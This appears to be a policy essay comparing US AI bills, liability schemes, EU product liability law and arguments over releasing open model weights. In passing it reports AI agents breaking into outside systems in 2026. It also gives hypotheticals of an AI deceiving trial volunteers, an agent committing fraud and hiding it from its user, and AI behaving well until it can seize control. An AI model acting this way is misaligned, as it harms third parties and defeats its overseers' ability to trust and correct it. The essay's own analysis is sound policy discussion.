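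Özcan and colleagues argue that developers need common standards because of what can happen when each sets its own limits. In 2025 Anthropic applied extra protections to Claude Opus 4, a hosted model, because it might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that anyone could download, was updated in May of that year and scored higher than Opus 4 on combined tests of general ability. The comparison shows that one company's caution may do little if another company publishes a comparable model. It does not prove that R1 was as dangerous, because general ability is not the same as ability to help with weapons, and Anthropic had not disclosed its exact thresholds.

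### Licences and the bills in Congress

Under a licensing system, a developer must get permission before it releases a model, so the model stays private unless an official or an approved examiner is satisfied. Under an ordinary ban or a power to block, the developer can go ahead unless the government intervenes. The difference matters a great deal for open weights, because a government that notices the danger a week after release can't recall them.

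Support for compulsory restriction in the United States grew in the second half of 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders. They argued that voluntary commitments restrict companies only as much as the companies allow, and called for binding government standards and independent examination of models before deployment, including deployment within the company that built them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, cited the example of social media, arguing that Congress had left technology companies to regulate themselves for a decade and must not fail in the same way again.

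*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three substantial bills that members of Congress had put forward. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could block | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
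| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Any covered model that lacks approval for release | Newly introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside companies | A model that seems unacceptably dangerous, before release or by emergency order | Discussion draft in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a House bill from July |

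Of the three bills, only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Schiff announced it on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The bill also fits the asymmetry argument best, because a model stays unreleased if the regulator delays.

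The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators test models before a company uses them internally as well as before it releases them. Models would also have to meet government standards. The bill's sponsors, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to another release on Targeted News Service. Testing before internal use makes sense if the worry is irreversible harm, since a model can break into another company's network, or a thief can copy its weights, before any release.

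The bill would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, require limits on how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. It would hold developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, so it combines preventive rules with liability, much as Shavell recommends.

Maloy argues for the bill on the grounds that companies should bear the burden of proof. She says they "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Özcan and colleagues ask for much the same with their safety cases.

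The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version on 23 July with four cosponsors, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office. Its text, which her office published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable risk that a model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

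ARI objected that this version let developers decide whether to release seriously dangerous models, and that it would override state laws immediately while the federal system of outside checks would take years to build. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators behind a September Senate draft wanted the government to have the power to block releases but still planned to override state AI laws. Trahan's revised bill gives the government that power and leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not signed on to it, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

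None of the three bills is law. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### What the bills would mean for open weights

Hashim and colleagues describe no separate rule for open weights in any of the three bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model by the computing used to train it, so a model could qualify whether its developer hosted it or published its weights. Posting weights for anyone to download is a release in the ordinary sense of the word, so it would seem to need approval under the MONITOR Act.

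Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that treated open-source release as a form of deployment. It would have barred developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme and handed over materials such as code, training data and weights on request. As described, the bill required developers to cooperate with the evaluators. This is a weaker condition than a licence, which a developer could be refused even if it cooperated fully.

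Emergency powers are a poor substitute for prior approval when a company publishes a model's weights. An order from the Commerce Secretary could stop the company from distributing more copies, but it would not affect copies already downloaded. The Secretary would therefore have to know about the release in advance and act before it happened.

The legal test for using the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act might be hard to meet. Jacobs describes the power as covering models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The danger from open weights may be serious without being immediate, because it can depend on what somebody does with the model a year later. If officials read "immediate" strictly, they could conclude that they can't use the power before release, which is the only time it would work.

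The SAFE AI Act's timetable makes this problem worse. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Any weights that developers published in the meantime would stay in circulation after the stricter rules began.

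## The case for relying on liability after harm

All three bills in Congress would have officials or approved examiners judge a model before its release. Supporters of liability doubt that anyone can make that judgement well for such a new technology. They expect developers to make better decisions if they have to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell's four determinants explain why this approach might work for everyday harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has tried to extend it to irreversible catastrophes.

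### The argument against approval systems

Experts disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is. In *The case for AI liability*, a post on the Institute for Law & AI website, Weil (2025) argues that this disagreement favours liability. Safety rules impose costs from the start, so a legislature must judge how large the risks are before deciding which rules are worth having. If it guesses badly, the rules will be too lax or too strict. An approval system, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines, has the same problem, because its officials must decide which risks are acceptable while experts still disagree.

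Liability does not require experts to agree in advance on how much harm a model will cause. One group might expect $1 million of harm and another $1 billion. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm the model actually causes, whatever the experts predicted. If the model harms nobody, the developer pays nothing and has not had to delay its release.

Weil also argues that a developer has little reason to keep improving a model's safety once it is approved. Rules give companies a reason to comply but not to do more. Liability gives developers a reason to take any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs, including those no regulator has thought of, which developers are the most likely to find.

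This is a good argument against relying on approval alone, but a weaker one against requiring approval at all, because a government can use both approval and liability, as it does with medicines. Weil accepts part of this. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he saw a role for safety rules as long as obeying them did not protect a company from lawsuits.

Weil also wants liability to make developers delay risky deployments. If a developer thinks that deploying a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he would like the developer to hold it back for perhaps six months, until researchers have better tools for understanding it. He and supporters of restriction therefore agree that waiting can be valuable, but disagree about who should decide when to wait.

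### Contracts and strangers

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, objects that supporters of liability rely too much on tort law, the law under which people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts. He thinks that when a developer and a customer deal directly, their contract should mostly settle who bears which losses. A law firm might pay extra for a model whose provider accepts responsibility for errors, while a novelist might prefer a cheaper model with no such promise. A single tort rule would make both customers pay for the same protection. Ball also doubts that judges and juries should decide highly technical questions, or that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies much more careful.

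Contracts work less well when the provider writes all the terms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. But those customers can at least refuse the agent or choose another bank.

When someone's AI agent empties a stranger's bank account, the stranger never agreed to any terms and had no chance to demand a safer product. Weil regards this as the main reason for liability, because developers and users receive the benefits of a risky model while outsiders bear much of the harm. Without a legal claim, strangers would have to absorb losses that the developer could have prevented far more easily than they could.

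Ball accepts that contracts do not deal with catastrophes, but he suspects that other harms to strangers that contracts cannot handle are fairly rare. That view looks harder to defend after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The contract argument also has little bearing on most irreversible harm from published weights, because people harmed by a weapon or fraud that a downloaded model made possible will usually have no contract with the developer.

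### From negligence to strict liability

Strangers can already sue under US negligence law, but they have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. That is difficult when nobody knows how to build a reliably safe model.

As with the warehouses, negligence law does little to stop people from choosing risky activities. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, asking whether a developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a model. For a model with open weights, courts would then not consider the most important decision, whether to publish the weights.

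Weil therefore proposes strict liability for developing and deploying the most unpredictable systems. Courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities. A person who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for resulting injuries even if they took reasonable care, as Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for *Noema* magazine. Judges could add advanced AI to this category without new legislation, though he expects them to hesitate because they have never treated software this way.

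Some people who prefer courts to regulators would oppose a special rule for AI. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the general law of injury, contract and fraud can already deal with new technology. In his view, legislators lack the detailed and changing knowledge that good technology rules require, and large companies tend to shape those rules in their own favour. He would probably object less to applying an old doctrine to AI than to passing a new statute. But existing law does not solve Weil's main problem, because it has no way to charge for a catastrophe that nobody will survive to sue over.

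### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Even strict liability gives too little protection against the largest harms. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a developer whose model killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid damages for every death. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in cases like these, where compensation is not feasible.

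He proposes to charge developers for the risk of such a catastrophe when their systems cause a smaller harm. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky new drug cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer can pay for their injuries, but the accident also shows that the developer deployed a system that would deceive people to reach a goal, and such a system might have done something far worse. The court would therefore add punitive damages, on top of compensation, to cover the risk of the catastrophe that did not happen.

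Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of $10 trillion. The expected loss is

$10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion

The developer's expected payment for this risk should therefore be $1 billion, but it will pay only if a smaller, compensable accident happens first. If the chance of that accident is 50%, the court must add $2 billion to the ordinary damages, because a 50% chance of paying $2 billion is an expected payment of $1 billion. The court must add more if the accident is less likely.

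| Chance of a compensable warning accident | Extra damages needed if it happens |
|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion |

The scheme therefore depends on warning accidents being fairly common. If a developer created a risk with an expected harm of $1 billion and could pay at most $10 billion, it would face the right incentive if the chance of a warning accident were at least 10%. At 1%, it would expect to pay only $100 million.

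Weil told Filan, however, that the accidents do not have to happen for liability to deter a developer, which only has to expect that they probably will. If it can remove the danger for $300 million, it should do so to avoid an expected payment of $1 billion, and there may then be no accident or lawsuit. Filan replied that ten cases would still be better than one, because jury awards vary and some victims never sue. Weil agreed that a few cases would help.

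### Dividing the award

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share of the extra damages:

*S* = *N* × (*c* / *C*) × (*e* / *E*)

*N* is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate, $1 billion in the example. The victim's own harm is *c*, and *C* is all the compensable harm that the developer should have expected. The last fraction measures how closely this kind of accident is connected to the catastrophe. *e* is 1 if precautions that halved the victim's expected harm would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would reduce that risk by only 10%. *E* is the average of *e* across all compensable harms.

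The last fraction accounts for the possibility that a developer might prevent one kind of accident without reducing the risk of catastrophe. For instance, it could train its model never to lie to trial volunteers without making it more trustworthy elsewhere. Developers owe more of the extra damages for accidents closely connected to the catastrophe, so they gain most by preventing those.

The formula also raises the extra damages if a developer makes accidents rarer without making a catastrophe less likely. If the chance of an accident falls from 50% to 25%, the extra damages rise from $2 billion to $4 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $1 billion. But Weil acknowledges that a developer that eliminates the accidents completely would pay nothing, even though the risk of catastrophe is unchanged.

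The formula gives the same figures as the table only if *C* is the harm expected in advance. Suppose an accident had a 1% chance of happening and did $100 million of harm. The expected harm was $1 million, so the victims together would receive 100 times *N*, or $100 billion. Weil suggests, however, that juries could estimate *C* from the harm a system has actually done, which is accurate only when the accident was nearly certain to happen. In this example, the victims would receive only $1 billion in total, and a developer with a 1% chance of paying that would expect to pay $10 million, a hundredth of what it should.

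Weil uses actual harm because a developer will presumably take a system off the market once it has misbehaved. This is plausible for a hosted model, but nobody can withdraw published weights, so the accidents and the risk of catastrophe could continue for years. For open weights, the scheme therefore has to reduce harm almost entirely before release, by making developers reluctant to publish dangerous models.

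### Where the scheme could fail

Some catastrophes might come without a warning accident. An AI system might behave well until it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, or the first serious misuse of a model might cause a pandemic. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his scheme would not deter risks of this kind, but he thinks many dangerous systems would reveal themselves before causing a catastrophe. A system whose only goal was to finish its drug trial might not try to avoid being caught afterwards, and another might try to seize control of a server and fail.

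The break-ins of 2026 support Weil on this point because they show that AI agents can exceed their limits in ways that people notice and that do limited damage. They are much weaker evidence about biological weapons, because a court can learn little from an agent entering the wrong computer system about whether a model could help someone start an epidemic. Weil's scheme therefore looks more promising for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes than for people who deliberately misuse a model.

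Juries would also face the disagreement that liability was supposed to avoid, because they would have to estimate *N*. If the chance of a $10 trillion loss is 1 in 10,000, a warning accident that had a 50% chance of happening should carry $2 billion in extra damages. If the chance of the loss is 1 in a million, that falls to $20 million. Weil suggests that specialists list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then test whether the model is capable of each one and how likely it would be to do it. He argues that juries could make large mistakes as long as they did not consistently err in one direction.

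Weil adds that a jury has an easier task than a regulator, who must know both how large a risk is and what to do about it. This is true when the regulator is writing detailed safety rules. But a regulator deciding whether to delay a release only needs to know whether the risk is above some threshold, which may be easier than putting a price on it.

Liability also works poorly when no court can reach the developer. The developer may have no assets in the country where the harm occurs, and governments that use AI can often claim immunity. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot from an open American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, a patient may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is responsible. Open weights make such arrangements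 easy because the local company does not need an account with the developer.

### Gans's model of research direction

The economist Joshua Gans supports liability for a different reason: it leaves people free to improve a harmful technology until it is worth using. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models researchers who can work on two versions of a technology. Either version might be harmful, and people find out only by using it. Once there is evidence of harm, a regulator can ban research on the harmful version, ban its use, tax its use, or make its users and suppliers liable for the harm.

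Suppose A turns out to cause harm of 15 and provide benefits of 10. People should stop using it for now. But further research might double its benefits to 20, which would make it worth using. A ban on using A removes the reason to do that research. A tax of 15 also stops people from using the current version, but they would pay it to use the improved one, so researchers still have a reason to continue.

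Liability has a further advantage when nobody yet knows whether B is harmful. Suppose B has a one-in-five chance of causing 15 of harm, so the expected harm is 3. In the model, the regulator can tax only proven harm, so it does not tax B. Under liability, people who use B must consider that they may have to pay damages later. If they could lose at most the 10 they gain from B, they would expect to pay 2 (one-fifth of 10), which is less than the expected harm of 3 but closer to it than zero.

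Gans finds that liability always does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research. These results depend on the harm being moderate. If A caused 30 of harm, even the improved version would not be worth using, and Gans says the case for prohibition would be stronger. He also finds more reason for caution if researchers can discover harms in the laboratory, because society can then learn about a danger without first suffering it.

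The model also leaves out irreversibility, which Gans suggests as a topic for future work. In the model, users can switch freely from A to B once they learn that A is harmful, and all the harm from A then stops. This is roughly true of a hosted AI system, which its developer can withdraw, but not of one whose weights have been published. Gans's results are therefore a good argument against banning a technology that society could still abandon, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to allow a release that nobody can reverse.

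### The law in Europe

The European Union is about to extend strict liability to software, including AI. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, manufacturers must pay for harm from defective software, as with other products, even if they were not careless. The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought the start date forward by one day from the original text.

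A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve countries had drafts. Another seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

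The directive should make it harder for developers to escape lawsuits. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that a court may presume a defect if a product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Manufacturers are also responsible if they fail to supply safety updates while a product remains under their control. It is less clear how far that duty extends to published model weights.

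The directive is still much narrower than Weil's proposal:

- A victim needs a defective product, whereas Weil would make developers pay for harm from a dangerous activity whether or not anything was defective.
- It covers injuries to people but not purely financial losses, as ActuIA notes.
- Countries may let a manufacturer off if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany, Sweden and several others plan to keep this defence, while Finland does not. It could excuse a developer from paying for the kind of surprising harm that worries people most about AI.
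- Article 2 excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model would probably qualify. A company that gives away weights to attract business might not.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, with the presumptions that Sarel examined, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October, while centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

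### Proposals in the United States

Weil helped to design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, a narrow version of strict liability for harm to strangers. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities with fraudulent emails and hides this from the user. Under existing law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, which may be impossible. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims showed that a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the agent's conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

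Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew, and it is doubtful whether an AI system intends anything. The bill would let a court draw the same conclusion about an AI system's intent or knowledge as it would about a person who behaved the same way, unless the developer could show otherwise. The SAFE AI Act would create similar liability under federal law.

Punitive damages would need a much larger legal change. US courts generally award them only for malice or recklessness, and Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for basing them on injuries that never happened. He told Filan that courts were unlikely to make this change, since they had not adopted a similar proposal from Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky. He thinks legislation is more likely to succeed. In February, Weil was still proposing strict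 liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance in a talk at Harvard College (2026).

Legislation could also let developers know their liability before they decide whether to publish a model's weights, whereas a court can announce a rule only when it decides a case, after somebody has suffered harm.

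## The case for releasing model weights by default

Supporters of release by default start from the benefits of published weights, while supporters of restriction and supporters of liability treat them mainly as a source of danger. Some of the benefits exist only because nobody can take the weights back. A hospital that builds a tool on a hosted model has to trust the provider not to retire the model, raise the price or close the hospital's account. If the hospital has its own copy of the weights, it can keep using the tool whatever the developer does later.

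A policy of releasing weights by default can allow exceptions. *Responsibility follows control* accepts that a government may sometimes need to block a model, but argues that this should be rare. It argues instead for rules aimed at whoever controls each decision, as laws on alcohol and driving are. Drivers must stay below a blood-alcohol limit, bars need a licence, and in many US states a bar can be liable if it serves someone who is visibly drunk and later hurts somebody.

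### What open weights allow

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes several benefits of open weights, beginning with research. With the weights, outsiders can study how a model works inside, test its safety and repeat one another's experiments. Developers of hosted models regularly retire old versions, and then nobody can check a result that depended on one. Safety filters on hosted models can also block legitimate research. One group wanted to simulate how people behave, including how they insult each other, and most hosted models would have suppressed the insults.

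Open weights also help with privacy. A bank can run the model on its own computers without sending customer records to anyone. It can fine-tune the model on those records, or adapt it to a language the developer neglected. With a hosted model, the developer alone decides for everybody what the model will and won't do. People who have the weights can change those decisions, which is useful if the developer chose poorly but dangerous if they want help with a crime.

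Open weights let small companies build on models they could never afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024, and leading models now cost far more. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that when open models nearly match the leading ones within a few quarters, parts of the market are becoming a commodity. Customers can then switch suppliers more easily. But open weights do little to reduce concentration among the companies that make chips and run data centres.

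Supporters also expect open weights to strengthen defence. Security-BERT, a fine-tuned open model, detects cyber threats without passing a company's data to an outside AI provider. Supporters argue that if attackers will have powerful tools anyway, schools and small hospitals should have them too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, replies that giving both sides the same model on the same day is a bad outcome, because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching, so defenders need a better model and need it earlier. This is a good argument for a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get a model before the public does, but a weaker one for never publishing the model, since defenders eventually finish patching.

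If a government blocks a release, these losses fall mostly on people who would never have misused the model. Few of them will know what they missed, so they are unlikely to complain, whereas the victims of a misused model may be easy to find. A regulator could therefore underestimate the losses even if it tried to be fair. Supporters of release sometimes overstate its benefits, however. Much research requires the training data, which developers of open-weight models often keep private.

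### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights should be judged by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with other tools, such as search engines or hosted models. A release adds little risk if those tools already make the same harm possible. For example, a language model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but this is weak evidence of marginal risk if the same information is already online.

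They propose six steps for measuring this added risk, and try them on two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who poses it | Hackers, from individuals to governments, look for flaws to exploit | People alter photographs of acquaintances or celebrities |
| 2. Estimate the risk without open models | Attackers already had automatic search tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
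| 3. List the existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take down known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Unskilled users could make images of specific people, and there were real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders could use the same models | Adapting is hard, since some of these models run on a phone |
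| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to good tools | People will go on misusing models already in circulation |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The fourth step uses the second and third as its baseline. An open model that writes fraudulent emails adds little risk if people already send millions of them and spam filters catch the model's emails as reliably as the rest. The fifth step allows for defences that do not exist yet. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. They concluded that those six could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

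The framework is useful because it separates dangers that people often discuss together. But its low rating for software flaws is out of date. That rating relied on the absence of known cases and the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By August 2026, the White House was selecting models for government testing based on their hacking ability.

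Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework cannot show whether to release a model, because it does not compare the added risk with the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding it. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. This omission is more serious for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them if an unexpected danger appears.

People who agree on all six steps can still disagree about what to do when evidence is missing. Supporters of release think governments have no reason to intervene without evidence of added risk, while supporters of restriction think developers should wait until they have evidence of safety.

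### The NTIA report

The US government used the idea of marginal risk in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which President Biden had requested in an executive order the year before. NTIA, which received 332 public comments, counted a risk or a benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It was greater with open weights than with a comparable model whose weights were private.
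- It was greater than with other technologies, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- It went beyond what models with already published weights made possible.

NTIA considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor them, or accept or promote them, and chose monitoring. It concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for action, and restrict future models if the risks passed them.

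NTIA wanted the government to track, among other things, how long open models take to catch up with hosted ones. It expected the abilities of leading hosted models to appear in open models within months or years. This lag strengthens the case for monitoring, because officials can discover a danger in a hosted model, which its provider can still withdraw, and then prepare for open models with the same ability.

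NTIA acknowledged two ways its plan could still fail. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model was public, and the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. NTIA wanted to keep the option of restricting weights later, but for any particular model that option ends when the developer publishes the weights.

### Small risks that add up

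The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues warns that small increases in risk can add up across releases. This objection applies especially to NTIA's third condition, because each release changes what the next one is compared against.

Suppose a regulator blocks any model that would add more than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious attack. Ten developers publish models one after another, and each model adds 0.3 points to the risk already created by the earlier ones. Every model passes, but together they raise the chance by 3 points. If the regulator had compared each model with what was available at the start, it would have blocked the second one, because that model would have brought the total increase to 0.6 points.

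Irreversibility makes this problem worse. The providers of ten hosted models could withdraw them when the total risk became alarming. Published weights are hard to recall, so the baseline for the next comparison can keep rising and is hard to lower.

Once nine models are out, blocking the tenth would prevent only 0.3 points of risk, as a supporter of release could point out, and it would be unfair to blame the tenth developer for all 3 points. But a regulator has to choose a rule for the whole series before it knows how many models there will be. The benefit of each new release also shrinks as similar models accumulate, because researchers who already have nine open models gain much less from a tenth than they did from the first. NTIA applied its three conditions to benefits as well as risks, so a supporter who counts only the marginal risk of a release should count only its marginal benefit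 too.

### US policy in late 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and US policy no longer follows NTIA's plan. In June 2026 Trump signed an order giving the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The administration also considered limiting open-weight models, according to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). Nvidia organised an open letter against such limits in July. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign.

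The White House showed leading companies its testing framework on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that developers would voluntarily submit closed US models with the most advanced hacking abilities for testing before release. US open-weight models are exempt, although Xinhua reports that they could face review after a breakthrough in capability. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the tests would be risky. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the voluntary scheme as licensing in practice.

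The government therefore tests hosted models, which their providers could withdraw, and exempts open models, which nobody could withdraw after release. A policy based on irreversibility would do the opposite. The current policy makes some sense if the most capable models are hosted, because testing them reveals new dangers early. But the early warning helps only if somebody also tests open models that have caught up, before their developers publish them.

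It is hard to judge whether that will happen, because the White House had not published the framework when Conner wrote on 13 October. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. Developers who have not seen it cannot know what would end the exemption. The exemption also does not amount to active support, since the White House's list of 15 critical technologies leaves out open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

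### Could restriction make things worse?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access can move risk elsewhere without reducing it. If they have no supervised alternative, some people who lose legal access to a capable model will turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers or smuggled hardware, where nobody is watching for misuse.

Most of the evidence on whether restricting model weights would backfire comes from other kinds of restriction. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips in about eight months, despite export controls. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not that the restrictions backfired. The export controls may have stopped far more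 chips than the smugglers moved, and an employee using a banned chatbot is very different from someone trying to build a weapon.

Gomes has a stronger argument about sovereignty, a country's ability to run important systems without depending on foreign governments or companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have centres that offer the chips AI needs. Most countries cannot train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt it to their own languages and laws. Without open weights, they would have to send their data to foreign providers, which could cut them off. Conner lists as an open question whether the US framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, so even a friendly country has some reason to worry.

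This is a good reason to leave most models open. It is less persuasive for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the harm would spread beyond the country that wants the model. A developer could also give a government its own copy under strict security, without publishing the weights. That would protect the government against losing access, but not the country's universities and small companies, and every extra copy could leak.

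Gomes would keep weights open and put the safeguards in hardware, for instance in chips that verify what they are running and limit large unverified jobs. Gomes's own evidence shows a gap in this plan, because people can already run smaller models on ordinary computers, and the chips now in use would have to be replaced or adapted. Gomes also points out that restricting weights does not stop people from removing safeguards, since researchers did this to a hosted OpenAI model with ten training examples and less than $0.20. But OpenAI can change or close the service they used.

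### The judge and the hydrogen bomb

Some supporters of release object to restriction on legal grounds, even if it would work. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, an order that stops someone from publishing. They are more willing to allow penalties afterwards. US law therefore already strongly favours corrective over preventive control of speech. If weights are speech, the government would need an exceptional reason to require a licence for publishing them.

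The *Progressive* case of 1979 is a rare example of a judge finding such a reason. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance and only a few undergraduate science courses, spent about six months figuring out how a hydrogen bomb works. He visited weapons facilities and interviewed staff with official permission. He and his editors wanted to show that government secrecy was futile and prevented proper debate about nuclear weapons. *The Progressive* sent his article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained secrets and offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine decided to publish.

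The magazine argued in court that Morland had used public information. The government answered that harmless facts could become dangerous once someone had selected and combined them. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) found that the article contained important ideas that were not public. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes large factories and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. By his count, 26 years had passed since the first American test, and only five countries had a hydrogen bomb.

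The magazine's supporters said that other countries would get the bomb eventually. Warren thought delay could still be valuable, and pointed out that Germany's V-1 and V-2 weapons had come too late to change the course of the Second World War. His main argument, though, was that people can overthrow a dictator, repeal a bad law or correct a judge's mistake, but cannot bring back the dead. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He offered the two sides mediation, and when they did not agree to it, he issued the injunction.

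The secret then came out in several ways. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with detailed bomb designs on a library shelf at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. Warren ruled that officials had declassified it by mistake, so it did not count as public. Physicists at another government laboratory complained that the government's court filings had confirmed that Morland's design was largely right. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described a design in a letter to a senator, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without ruling on Warren's reasoning (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979).

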